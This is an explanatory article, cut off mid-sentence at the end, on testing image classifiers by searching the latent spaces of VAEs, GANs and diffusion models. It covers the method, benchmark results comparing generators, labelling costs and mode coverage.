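# Test generation in the latent space of generative models

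## What latent-space test generation is

Latent-space test generation is a method for finding the mistakes of a trained neural network, usually an image classifier, by testing it on inputs from a generative model. A generative model learns from a collection of examples, such as photographs or handwritten digits, to make new examples of the same kind. Its generator, which is also a neural network, makes each image from a short list of numbers called a latent vector. The space of all such vectors is the latent space. The tester varies the latent vector, passes each resulting image to the classifier, and keeps the images that the classifier gets wrong.

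The generative models used most often are the variational autoencoder (VAE) and the generative adversarial network (GAN). Both can produce images that look far more natural than those made by altering pixels at random. However, a generator cannot produce everything the real world contains, and nobody has checked the labels of the images it produces.

### Why testers look beyond the test set

The usual way to test a classifier is to hold back some of the labelled data during training and count the errors on it afterwards. A good classifier makes few. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, used a version of LeNet, an early network for reading handwritten digits, with a test accuracy of 98.71%. That is about 129 mistakes, spread over ten classes, on the 10,000 test images of MNIST, the standard collection of such digits. A tester who wants more mistakes can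 collect and label new images, but finding each one takes about 78 images at this accuracy and 1,000 at 99.9%. Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2020), in *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers*, give this growing effort as a reason to generate tests automatically. The held-back images also come from the same collection as the training images, and Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, warn that the two sets together may not cover all the kinds of input the classifier receives in use.

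Many test generators therefore start from a labelled image and change its pixels slightly. The label usually stays correct, because a small change rarely turns one digit into another. But the tests stay close to images the tester already had, and the noise they contain may never occur in practice.

Searching all possible images is impractical because so few of them are realistic. A greyscale image in the MNIST format has 28 by 28 pixels with 256 possible values each, so there are 256^784 possible images, or roughly 10^1888, and almost none of them are digits. Byun and colleagues put the chance of hitting a realistic image at random close to zero. Guiding the search with a score does not solve this problem. In *SINVAD*, Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020) guided a pixel search and a latent-space search toward the same target score, and the pixel search ended in shapeless static while the latent search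 ended in something like a digit.

Latent-space search relies on the manifold assumption, which holds that real data concentrate near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible inputs. A manifold is a space that looks flat from close up, as the surface of the Earth does. That surface curves through three dimensions, but two numbers, latitude and longitude, specify any place on it. Similarly, an MNIST image of a handwritten digit is stored as 784 pixel values, but if the assumption holds, it could then be described by many fewer numbers, for properties such as slant, stroke width and loop size. Maryam and colleagues tested a GAN for MNIST that took 100 numbers as input and a GAN for ImageNet, a large collection of colour photographs, that took 128. The ImageNet classifier under test took 150,528 pixel values.

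Nobody can specify where this thin region (the data manifold) lies, so the method uses a generator that learns an approximation of it from the training images.

### The variational autoencoder

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the VAE, which consists of an encoder and a decoder trained together. The encoder takes an image $x$ and outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each latent dimension, so an image corresponds to a distribution over latent vectors instead of a single point. Training draws one vector $z$ from that distribution by computing $z = \mu + \sigma \odot \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The decoder, which a tester later uses as the generator, turns $z$ back into an image.

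Training minimises, over all images in the training set,

$$\text{loss}(x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big), \qquad p(z) = \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Here $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's cloud for the image and $p(x|z)$ is the probability that the decoder assigns to the original image given $z$. The part with the logarithm is the reconstruction cost: it is high when the decoder fails to give back the image that went in. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It compares the cloud with the prior $p(z)$, a standard Gaussian centred on zero, and for a Gaussian cloud it works out as

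$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\big)$$

which is zero when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1. The two costs pull against each other. Reconstruction alone would favour small, widely separated clouds, with empty space between them where the decoder has had no practice. The divergence keeps the clouds broad and near the centre, so that they overlap and the decoder can make something sensible of most points there.

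A tester can use the Gaussian prior to decide which latent vectors to try. Byun and colleagues calculate that with two latent dimensions, the prior has a density of about 0.0585 at the point (1, 1) and only 0.0000196 at (3, 3). Training put almost no images near (3, 3), so a vector there may well decode to an unrecognizable image. They also plotted MNIST digits in such a two-dimensional space. Digits of the same class cluster together, but the 4s and 9s overlap, and a point from the shared area may decode to an image that resembles both. Apparent failures are easy to find in that area, but it is harder to say whether they should count as failures.

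### The generative adversarial network

A GAN also consists of two networks, but they have opposed objectives. The generator $G$ turns a random latent vector $z$ into an image. The discriminator $D$ receives an image, real or generated, and outputs the probability that it is real. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, likened the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Their formula for the contest is

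$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z)}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this value and the generator to lower it. Suppose the discriminator gives every real image 0.9 and every generated image 0.1. Each logarithm is then about −0.105, and the value is −0.21. As the generated images improve, the discriminator gets worse at telling them from real ones, and the value falls. When the discriminator can do no better than 0.5 on every image, the value is −log 4, about −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, against the best possible discriminator, the value reaches this minimum only if the generator reproduces the distribution of the real data exactly. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity. Real GANs do not achieve this exact match, and the same paper describes a collapse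 in which too many latent vectors lead to the same image.

This set-up has no way to map an image back to a latent vector. A VAE includes an encoder, so the tester can find any test image's place in the latent space. A GAN has no encoder by default, so Zhao, Dua and Singh had to train a separate network, which they called an inverter. Its loss penalises the difference between an image and the image that the generator makes from its inverted vector. It also penalises the difference between a random latent vector and the vector recovered by generating an image from it and inverting that image.

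### Generators that take a class label

A new image has no label, so the tester cannot tell a mistake from a correct answer. Software testers call this the oracle problem. A conditional generator partly solves it because it takes the desired class as a second input, which can serve as the label.

Mirza and Osindero (2014), in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, made the change by giving the label $y$ to both networks of a GAN:

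$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\log D(x|y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z)}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z|y))\big)\big]$$

The discriminator now evaluates whether an image is a convincing example of class $y$, so the generator scores poorly if it produces a realistic 7 under the label 4. For ten digits, the label is a list of ten numbers, with a 1 in the position of the wanted digit and 0 everywhere else. In the simplest implementation, which the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021) describes, the programmer appends this list to the latent vector for the generator and to the image for the discriminator.

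The VAE has a conditional form too. Kingma, Rezende and colleagues (2014), in *Semi-supervised Learning with Deep Generative Models*, gave the class to the encoder and the decoder, which changes the loss to

$$\text{loss}(x, y) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z|x,y)}\big[\log p(x|y,z)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x,y)\,\|\,p(z)\big) - \log p(y)$$

where $p(y)$ is simply how common the class is. Since the label already determines which digit to draw, the latent vector is free to carry the rest, and in their model it came to hold the writing style. This is convenient for testing. The tester can hold the class at 4 and move through different ways of writing a 4. Still, the condition only makes an image of the wanted class more likely. A conditional generator can produce a bad 4, or a 9, when the label it received was 4.

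### One test from start to finish

Maryam and colleagues described a loop that works with any of these generators. It starts with a seed, which consists of a latent vector and the label that images generated from it should have. For a VAE, they encoded an image from the test set and used its known label. For a conditional GAN, they drew a random latent vector and chose the label themselves. The generator turns the latent vector into an image, and the classifier under test labels that image. If the classifier's label is already wrong, the loop drops the seed, because it is meant to find a change that turns a correct label into a wrong one.

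Otherwise the loop perturbs the latent vector,

$$z' = z + \delta\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

where $\delta$ sets the size of the step. It makes a batch of such variants (25 in their experiments), decodes each one, and obtains the classifier's probabilities for the resulting images. A fitness function then scores the variants. Theirs is a margin, the probability of the expected class $y$ minus the highest probability of any other class:

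$$\text{fitness}(x) = P_y(x) - \max_{i \neq y} P_i(x)$$

A lower score is better for the tester. A score near 1 means that the classifier gives the expected class almost all the probability, a score near zero means that another class is almost as probable, and a negative score means that another class is more probable. The loop keeps the variants with the lowest scores, makes new variants from them and repeats until a score is negative or it reaches a set number of rounds (250 in their case). The tester needs the classifier's output probabilities but no access to the network's internals.

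In an invented example, the seed decodes to a clear 4 with the expected label 4, and 9 is the strongest competing label throughout.

| Best image so far | Probability of 4 | Probability of 9 | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| After 10 rounds | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| After 20 rounds | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| After 26 rounds | 0.41 | 0.47 | −0.06 |

At −0.06 the loop returns the image. The two probabilities need not add up to 1, because the other eight digits share the remainder.

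### What the returned image may turn out to be

At this point the tester knows only that the classifier's output differs from the expected label, which makes the image a misclassification-inducing input. The loop cannot determine whether the image is valid, meaning that people recognise it as a digit, or whether it is label-preserving, meaning that people read it as the 4 it should be.

The image in the example could be any of three kinds, all with a fitness of −0.06. It might show a 4 whose two uprights lean toward each other at the top, but which everybody still reads as a 4. That input is valid and label-preserving, so the classifier has made a real mistake and the tester has a usable failure. If the uprights have met and closed the loop, people read a 9. The input is still valid but has not kept its label, so the classifier's answer is correct and the expected label is wrong. If the strokes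 have broken into blotches that nobody would take for a digit, the input is invalid.

This greatly affects the count of failures. In one of their MNIST runs, Maryam and colleagues started from 99 usable VAE seeds and obtained a misclassification-inducing input from each. Two people then judged each image, either picking a digit or marking it as no digit, and images on which they disagreed were left out. The judges found 73 of the 99 images valid, but only 36 of those had kept their label. Counting only those 36 lowers the success rate from 100% to about 36%.

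Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, supply notation that makes the conditions exact. Let $\mathcal{O}$ be the set of images that look realistic to people, $o(x)$ the class people give an image in that set, and $f(x)$ the classifier's answer. With $y$ as the expected label, a usable failure satisfies

$$x \in \mathcal{O}, \qquad o(x) = y, \qquad f(x) \neq y$$

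Their own definition is looser and requires only that $x \in \mathcal{O}$ and $o(x) \neq f(x)$. The two definitions differ slightly. If the 4 has turned into a 9 and the classifier outputs 3, the classifier is wrong, but so is the expected label, and the tester learns of the mistake only after a person relabels the image.

### Where the method comes from

The idea grew out of research on adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered, usually by faint pixel noise, so that a classifier changes its answer. Zhao, Dua and Singh objected that a classifier in use is unlikely to meet such noise and that it gives little insight into why the answer changed. They looked for natural adversarial examples instead. With $I$ for their inverter and $G$ for the generator of a GAN, the definition reads

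$$x^* = G(z^*), \qquad z^* = \arg\min_{\tilde z} \|\tilde z - I(x)\| \;\;\text{subject to}\;\; f(G(\tilde z)) \neq f(x)$$

The method starts at the latent vector of the original image and looks for the nearest one whose decoded image the classifier labels differently. Zhao and colleagues' basic search draws thousands of random vectors close to the start, widens the range a little at a time until some label changes, and takes the closest vector that changed it. Because the search needs no gradients, it also works on classifiers that are not neural networks. On 100 MNIST images, the average distance was 1.24 for a random forest (a classifier built from decision trees) with 90.45% test accuracy, and 1.61 for LeNet with 98.71%. Zhao and colleagues took this as a sign that the distance can measure robustness even without labelled data.

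With a better classifier, the search must move further from its starting point, and the resulting image looks less like the original. In a pilot study with 20 digits and 13 responses to each question, people judged 88% of the images made against the random forest to look handwritten, compared with 71% of those made against LeNet. The definition compares two of the classifier's predictions without referring to the true class, and the paper acknowledges that after a large perturbation an image may appear to belong to another class.

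Song and colleagues dropped the original image. They used a conditional GAN with an auxiliary classifier, an additional network that predicts an image's class during training, and searched the GAN's latent space for what they called unrestricted adversarial examples. Their loss rewards a wrong answer from the classifier under attack, keeps the latent vector near a random starting point so that the search does not keep finding the same image, and rewards agreement between the auxiliary classifier and the intended class. This agreement is a weak safeguard because, as *AT-GAN* (2019) points out, an image can satisfy a second classifier and still not look realistic to a person. Song and colleagues also had five paid workers label every image, with a button for images that showed no digit, and used the majority answer.

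Song and colleagues tried the attack on two MNIST classifiers with certified defences, which carry a mathematical guarantee against small pixel changes. The stronger defence guaranteed that changes of up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, could fool the classifier on at most 5.8% of images. The attack produced 1,000 images for each digit, all of which the classifier got wrong, and the workers assigned 88.8% of them to the intended digit. For the weaker defence the share was 86.6%. The shares for the digit 1 were much lower, at 57.3% and 48.3%, so about half the apparent successes for that digit were images that people read as something else or rejected. Song and colleagues note that the guarantee still holds, since it covers only small changes to existing images.

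In 2020 software engineers began using the idea for testing. A tester wants many different images, each with an expected output, whereas an attacker may need only one that works. Kang, Feldt and Yoo searched the latent space of a VAE for this purpose. Byun and colleagues used a two-stage conditional VAE, treated each test case as an image-label pair, and discarded any new latent vector too close to an earlier one with the same label. The approach has since spread beyond images. In *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems*, Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco (2026) test speech recognition by moving through the latent space of a text-to-speech model.

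## Choosing between a VAE and a GAN

A VAE's encoder lets a latent-space search start from a real, labelled image, while a GAN's images are often more realistic. Most papers on test generation pair one generator with one search method, so it is hard to tell which of the two produced the result. Maryam and colleagues ran the same search on both types of generator. Their benchmark is the best evidence for choosing between them, although the generators they compared differed in other ways.

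### How the benchmark worked

The search was a genetic algorithm, a version of the loop described earlier that also recombines its best candidates. In each round, it kept the 10 of its 25 latent vectors with the lowest fitness. It made 15 new vectors by joining the first part of one of these to the last part of another and adding random noise. If a round brought no improvement, the algorithm doubled the noise. It clamped the new vectors to the range of values seen in training.

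Maryam and colleagues set five tasks. Three used the datasets MNIST, SVHN (small colour photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (equally small colour images of ten kinds of animals and vehicles). The other two each used a single ImageNet class, teddy bear or pizza. For each task, every generator got 100 seeds and up to 250 rounds per seed.

Each experiment was run twice, once with a low starting step and once with a high one. The low step was a ten-thousandth of the range of the generator's latent values, and the high step was a thousandth. That range was measured from 1,000 seeds made with each generator.

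The VAEs were unconditional, meaning they took no class label, and the GANs were conditional. For ImageNet, the GAN was BigGAN, a much larger network than the one used for the other datasets. The benchmark also included Stable Diffusion 1.5, a diffusion model that takes a text prompt and generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. It serves here only as a reference for what a larger and slower model can do.

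Finally, 364 workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk judged the failures, two workers to each image.

### From seeds to usable failures

On MNIST with the high step, the counts fell as follows.

| Stage | VAE | GAN | Diffusion (reference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds tried | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Seeds the classifier labelled correctly | 99 | 99 | 87 |
| Misclassification-inducing inputs | 99 | 96 | 87 |
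| Valid inputs | 73 | 67 | 35 |
| Usable failures | 36 | 42 | 12 |

The search nearly always succeeded, so the number of misclassifications is weak evidence of which generator is better. The GAN produced six more than the VAE, but with 100 seeds each, the standard error of that difference is about seven. On this evidence, the two are equally good for MNIST.

The percentages in the row of valid inputs are best read as the share of misclassification-inducing inputs that both workers accepted. Maryam and colleagues left out images on which the two workers disagreed, but still divided by all the misclassification-inducing inputs, including the disputed ones. The VAE's validity of 73.74%, for example, is 73 out of 99. Some of the other 26 images were rejected by both workers and some by only one, and the published table does not separate the two groups.

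The other four tasks separate the generators more clearly. These are the results for the high step, again out of 100 seeds.

| Task | Correct seeds, VAE | Correct seeds, GAN | Usable failures, VAE | Usable failures, GAN | Usable failures, diffusion (reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 66 | 84 | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39 | 69 | 4 | 5 | 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 14 | 85 | 9 | 23 | 46 |
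| ImageNet, pizza | 25 | 99 | 15 | 44 | 63 |

The GAN leads in every row, though by only one image on CIFAR-10. With the low step, the VAE led by 7 to 5 on SVHN and by 5 to 4 on CIFAR-10, so the order on these two datasets is uncertain. Neither generator was much use on CIFAR-10, where each found only four or five real mistakes from 100 seeds, and this matters more than which one led. On the two ImageNet classes, the GAN produced between two and three times as many usable failures as the VAE, and the diffusion model beat both.

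### Why VAEs lose seeds on photographs

The VAE's main problem on complex images arises before the search begins, because a seed is usable only if the classifier correctly labels the VAE's reconstruction of a real image. The CIFAR-10 classifier had a reported accuracy of about 86% but correctly labelled only 39 of the 100 VAE reconstructions. The ImageNet classifier had an accuracy of 75% but recognised only 14 of the reconstructed teddy bears and 25 of the pizzas. Most of these errors must come from the reconstruction, since the classifiers would have labelled far more of the original photographs correctly.

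VAE images of complex scenes tend to be blurred because of the reconstruction loss. Suppose that the latent vector does not record the exact position of each hair in a teddy bear's fur, and that a certain pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). If the loss is the squared error, a decoder that outputs 0 has an average loss of 0.5, while one that outputs mid-grey (0.5) always has a loss of 0.25. The decoder therefore learns to replace fine texture with a smooth average. GAN training does not reward the generator for doing this, because the discriminator would soon learn that real fur is never uniformly grey.

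An MNIST digit has little fine texture to lose, which is why 99 of the 100 VAE seeds survived there.

The few ImageNet seeds that survived gave surprisingly good results. With the low step on pizza, the VAE turned 21 of its 25 correct seeds (84%) into usable failures, compared with 36 of 99 (36%) for the GAN. The VAE also needed an average of only 13 rounds, compared with 173 for the GAN. Maryam and colleagues attribute the speed to the VAE's smoother latent space, where changing the vector affects the image more directly.

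Another possible explanation is that a blurred pizza the classifier only just recognises needs a very small change to become a failure, and such a small change is unlikely to turn it into something else. If so, many of these failures mainly show that the classifier performs badly on blurred images, which a tester could find out more easily by blurring real photographs. The number of rounds is consistent with both explanations.

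### Claims that the counts do not support

The benchmark's table of results is a better source than its summary statements. Maryam and colleagues write that diffusion models preserved up to 32 times more labels than GANs on CIFAR-10 with the high step, but their counts are 37 and 5, a ratio of 7.4. They also write that GANs produced up to seven times more label-preserving inputs than the other generators on the simpler datasets. This claim refers mainly to the high step, where the largest ratio is 15 to 4 on SVHN, or 3.75. Both claims match differences (37 − 5 = 32, and 15 − 8 = 7 for the GAN and the VAE on SVHN), so the researchers may have reported differences as multiples.

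GANs had the worst label preservation on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, measured as the share of valid images that kept their label, but a GAN can still produce more usable failures than a VAE. For the teddy bear with the high step, the share was 32% for the GAN and 64% for the VAE. However, the GAN had 71 valid images and the VAE had 14, so the GAN supplied 23 usable failures and the VAE supplied 9. A tester who wants a large set of failures should therefore compare the counts, though the share matters more when labelling is the main expense.

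The paper's advice on step size is also too optimistic. It concludes that larger steps speed up the search without compromising validity or label preservation. Larger steps did save time, cutting the average search on MNIST from 245 rounds to 63 for the VAE and from 242 to 107 for the GAN. The number of usable failures there also rose, from 2 to 36 for the VAE and from 5 to 42 for the GAN, because the low step rarely found any failure within 250 rounds.

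But the larger step lowered validity in six of the ten comparisons for VAEs and GANs. The largest drop was for the VAE on CIFAR-10, from 17 valid images out of 32 to 12 out of 39. The VAE's label preservation also fell on four of the five tasks. On pizza, the larger step reduced the VAE's usable failures from 21 to 15 but raised the GAN's from 36 to 44. Some of these changes are small enough to be chance, but they give a tester good reason to try both step sizes on a few dozen seeds before choosing one.

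### Other differences between the generators

The benchmark held the search constant, but the VAEs and GANs differed in more than their type.

The GAN received a class label throughout the search, which should help keep the image in its class. The VAE received no label, so whether its image kept the original label depended entirely on staying close to the real image it started from. The benchmark did not include a conditional VAE, so the GAN's lead on SVHN could come from the label input.

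The latent spaces also had different sizes. The VAEs used 400 numbers for MNIST, 800 for SVHN, 1,024 for CIFAR-10 and 512 for ImageNet. The GANs used 100 for the first three and 128 for ImageNet. This affects how far a mutation moves. If the search adds noise of size $\delta$ to each of $d$ numbers, the typical distance moved is

$$\|\delta\,\epsilon\| \approx \delta\sqrt{d}$$

With the same $\delta$, a mutation covers a distance of $32\delta$ in the CIFAR-10 VAE and $10\delta$ in the GAN. Maryam and colleagues adjusted $\delta$ to the range of values in each latent space but not to the number of dimensions, so the steps they used in the two models were not equivalent.

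Another weakness of the ImageNet comparison is that it matched BigGAN, a leading research model designed for ImageNet, with a VAE whose design came from a notebook on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. A stronger VAE might have kept more than 14 or 25 seeds. The use of BigGAN also explains the odd result that the GANs produced more correct seeds on the ImageNet classes than on CIFAR-10. The diffusion model differed too, because its developers had trained it on a huge outside collection of images before Maryam and colleagues adapted it to each dataset.

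### Evidence from other studies

*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) compared five test generators, two of which use generative models. SINVAD, a search by Kang and colleagues, uses a VAE for MNIST and SVHN, and adds noise to one element of the latent vector at a time. Feature Perturbations, a tool by Dunn and colleagues, uses a conditional GAN. It leaves the latent vector alone and changes the outputs of the GAN's first layers, which control large features of the image.

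Riccio and Tonella collected 100 inputs that caused misclassifications from each tool for MNIST and SVHN, and 20 for ImageNet. To limit the work, they used only the digit 5 and the class pizza. Two crowdworkers judged each image. The validity percentages exclude disputed images from the denominator, so they are not comparable with those in the later benchmark unless both are converted to counts.

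| Task | Tool and generator | Images on which both people agreed | Valid | Usable failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (100 images) | SINVAD, VAE | 96 | 96 | 56 |
| MNIST (100 images) | Feature Perturbations, GAN | 94 | 93 | 50 |
| SVHN (100 images) | SINVAD, VAE | 74 | 67 | 6 |
| SVHN (100 images) | Feature Perturbations, GAN | 75 | 61 | 28 |
| ImageNet pizza (20 images) | SINVAD, BigGAN | 10 | 6 | 5 |
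| ImageNet pizza (20 images) | Feature Perturbations, BigGAN | 20 | 20 | 20 |

On MNIST the VAE did slightly better than the GAN. The benchmark had the opposite order, which is another sign that the two are about equal there. On SVHN the GAN was again well ahead. The two judges disagreed on about a quarter of the SVHN images, so some of the low validity on SVHN in the later benchmark may reflect disagreement about small, unclear photographs.

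The ImageNet rows matter most for the choice of generator, because both tools used BigGAN there. SINVAD produced 5 usable failures out of 20, and Feature Perturbations produced 20. Riccio and Tonella think the likely reason is that Feature Perturbations keeps the values inside the generator within the range observed during training, while SINVAD does not. A good generator can evidently give poor tests if the search goes outside that range. Twenty images of a single class is a small sample, but the gap is larger than most of those between VAEs and GANs in the benchmark.

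Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, likewise found that the search method affects the results when the type of generator stays fixed. They used style-based GANs, a later design that controls the image layer by layer, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing). Mixing the latent vectors of two images, and using binary search to find the right mixture, exposed more faults than pulling random vectors toward the average. The mixed images were also more diverse and more often valid.

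Newer designs combine parts of both families. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2025) presents ARGUS, a tool built around a vector-quantised VAE (VQ-VAE). A VQ-VAE learns a fixed list of latent codes, called the codebook, and replaces each vector the encoder produces with the nearest code before decoding. If a tester's change produces an unfamiliar vector, this step maps it back to codes the decoder was trained on. ARGUS keeps the encoder and adds two GAN-style discriminators during training, one for the latent vectors and one for the finished images, to penalise unrealistic output.

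ARGUS makes a test by moving an image's latent vector part of the way toward that of an image from another class. When the vector moved 30% of the way, the classifiers got 44% to 63% of the images wrong, depending on the dataset. But all four competing methods changed pixels, so these figures do not show that ARGUS's hybrid model beats an ordinary VAE or GAN. Ten students rated the realism of the images against the originals but did not identify their class. A 4 moved 30% of the way toward a 9 may no longer be a 4, so nobody can tell from the error rate how many of the failures were usable.

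In *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026) later compared three latent-space tools: SINVAD, their own VQ-VAE tool LATTE, and Mimicry, which searches a StyleGAN and is covered in a later section. Each tool could make 10,000 tests from each of 100 seeds. For one MNIST classifier, the reported failure counts were 322 for SINVAD, 2,451 for Mimicry and 2,982 for LATTE. SINVAD found at least one failure for 32% of the seeds, compared with 99% for Mimicry and 100% for LATTE.

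The ordinary VAE did far worse by these numbers, but, as Duan and colleagues point out, they compare whole tools, and each tool has its own search. A failure here is any image whose predicted class differs from its seed's, and nobody checked whether the true class had changed too. SINVAD's images were also closer to their seeds than Mimicry's, as measured by a separate image-recognition network. The LATTE paper gives two different counts for its own tool on another MNIST classifier at the default setting, 2,875 in the main comparison and over 4,300 in a later experiment, so small differences between the tools deserve little weight.

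In a better-controlled comparison in the same paper, Duan and colleagues trained an ordinary VAE and three VQ-VAEs of matched capacity with identical settings. All three VQ-VAEs had a lower Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) than the ordinary VAE, which means the statistics of their images were closer to those of real images. More of their images also lay in regions where real images are common. This is good evidence that a VQ-VAE makes more realistic images than an ordinary VAE of similar size. The comparison only covered image quality, so it is still unknown how many more usable failures a VQ-VAE gives.

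Researchers working with more complex images have mostly stopped using the ordinary VAE. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) uses StyleGAN and says that VAEs handle complex, context-rich images poorly. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026), Weissl, Riccio and colleagues consider both VAEs and GANs too limited for such data. They report that their diffusion-based method finds 20% to 100% more relevant failures than existing latent-space tools in a similar time. Their method also replaces the search, so the gain cannot be credited to the diffusion model alone.

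### What each generator costs

Maryam and colleagues trained their models on a single RTX 3090, a graphics card sold mainly for gaming, and measured how long each took.

| Dataset | Training, VAE | Training, GAN | Time per image, VAE | Time per image, GAN | Time per image, diffusion (reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6 minutes | 9 minutes | 0.27 ms | 0.70 ms | 961 ms |
| SVHN | 93 minutes | 86 minutes | 4.07 ms | 1.75 ms | 1,213 ms |
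| CIFAR-10 | 7 hours | 7.5 hours | 2.51 ms | 1.73 ms | 1,903 ms |
| ImageNet | 42 hours | 15 days | 11.92 ms | 20.68 ms | 1,946 ms |

For small images, the difference between a VAE and a GAN is too small to affect the choice. For ImageNet it is large, but the tester may be able to avoid it by using a pretrained model, as Riccio and Tonella did with BigGAN. The tester should then check what data the model was trained on, since it may not match the data of the classifier under test.

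The time per image matters because each search generates many images. On MNIST with the high step, the average VAE search lasted 63 rounds of 25 images. At 0.27 milliseconds per image, generating them would take less than half a second per seed and about 42 seconds for all 99 seeds. The same calculation gives about three minutes for the GAN and over 15 hours for the diffusion model, even though diffusion needed the fewest rounds. For pizza, it gives 41 minutes for the GAN and 12 hours for diffusion. These estimates assume the generator makes one image at a time, and they exclude the classifier's time. Batching would shorten all of them.

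With a VAE or a GAN, people's time is likely to cost more than computer time. If two people check every failure, the VAE on MNIST takes 198 judgements to yield 36 usable failures, or 5.5 for each, and the GAN takes between four and five for each. On CIFAR-10, the VAE takes about 20 judgements for each usable failure and the GAN about 28, compared with fewer than five for diffusion, so a slow generator can cost less overall if it saves enough labelling.

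### Which one to use

For small, simple images such as handwritten digits, a VAE is the sensible default. It gives about as many usable failures as a GAN, trains in minutes and comes with an encoder. For small photographs with cluttered backgrounds, such as the house numbers in SVHN, a conditional GAN is probably better. It did better on SVHN in both studies that had people check the labels, although the label input may be the reason.

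For images as varied as CIFAR-10, basic VAEs and GANs are both poor choices. A stronger GAN, such as a style-based one, or a diffusion model is a better option, though the diffusion model takes longer to run. For large photographs, a pre-trained conditional GAN such as BigGAN is better than a VAE if one exists for the right classes. Training such a GAN from scratch is hard to justify unless the tests have to run quickly and often, since Maryam and colleagues adapted an existing diffusion model in half an hour.

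The need for an encoder can outweigh these considerations. A tester may want to start from particular real images, such as those a classifier got right just before an accident, and explore similar ones. A VAE can do this directly. For complex images, a VQ-VAE is worth trying first because it also has an encoder and produces more realistic images. Alternatively, a tester can train an inverter for a GAN, as Zhao, Dua and Singh did, and check that the recovered images still look like the originals.

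A short trial will often show which generator to use. The tester makes 100 seeds with each available generator and counts how many the classifier labels correctly. If the classifier mislabels more than half of a VAE's seeds, as it did on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the VAE is probably too weak for the data. A generator can pass this check and still be a poor choice. The classifier correctly labeled 66 of the SVHN VAE's seeds, but the VAE still produced only eight usable failures. Before starting a full run, the tester should also run the search on the correctly labeled seeds and have two people label the first 50 failures.

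## Checking which inputs the generator cannot produce

A trial run shows how many usable failures a generator yields, but it doesn't show which inputs the generator cannot produce. If a VAE trained on handwritten digits cannot produce a 7 with a bar through its stem, no search of its latent space will show whether the classifier recognizes one. Before relying on the tests, the tester should check how much of the real data's variety the generator can produce (its mode coverage) and what kinds of input are missing.

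### How inputs go missing

The size of the latent vector partly determines which images a generator cannot produce. A generator that takes 100 numbers can produce at most a 100-dimensional set of images, however many pixels each image has. If the latent vector were a single number and each image had only two pixels, the generator's outputs would form a curve in a plane, and a point chosen at random from the plane would almost certainly not lie on that curve. Real images contain dust, sensor noise and other accidental details that a short list of numbers cannot encode, so the generator can reproduce almost none of them exactly.

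In *Bayesian Inversion Beyond the Generator's Range*, Roy, Zhao and Curtis (2026) make the same argument about geology, where researchers search a generator's latent space for underground structures that match seismic measurements. They also blame training errors and unrepresentative training examples. They describe an earlier study in which the generator had learned only layers of marine sediment, and the search gave inaccurate results when the true structure was a river channel.

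For testing, the generator only needs to be able to make an image close to the real one, so the checks below all rely on some measure of closeness.

A GAN can also omit whole modes, which are clusters of similar data, such as all the 4s with an open top. This is called mode dropping. The generator's loss averages over generated images only, so a real image unlike anything the generator produces adds nothing to it. The discriminator may learn that open-topped 4s are always real, but this does not help the generator unless it already makes something similar. In a related fault, mode collapse, many latent vectors lead to nearly the same image. *CADMA* (2026) notes that researchers do not use the two terms consistently.

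A VAE's loss includes a reconstruction term for every training image, so ignoring any image raises the loss. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) compared several GANs and VAEs and confirmed many researchers' belief that VAEs tend to cover more modes than GANs but produce blurrier images.

VAEs have a different problem, called prior mismatch, when the tester draws random latent vectors. The reconstruction loss conflicts with the divergence term, so the encoder's distributions for the training images, taken together, only approximate the Gaussian prior. Some regions where the prior is dense may contain no training images, and vectors from there can decode to nonsense. The encoder may also put many images where the prior has low density. Suppose it places 2% of the training images above 3 on one latent dimension. A standard Gaussian puts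 only 0.135% of its draws there, so such images would appear about 15 times less often in the tests than in the data.

To look for this mismatch, the tester can encode the held-out images and examine each latent dimension $j$ separately. If the clouds together match the prior, then

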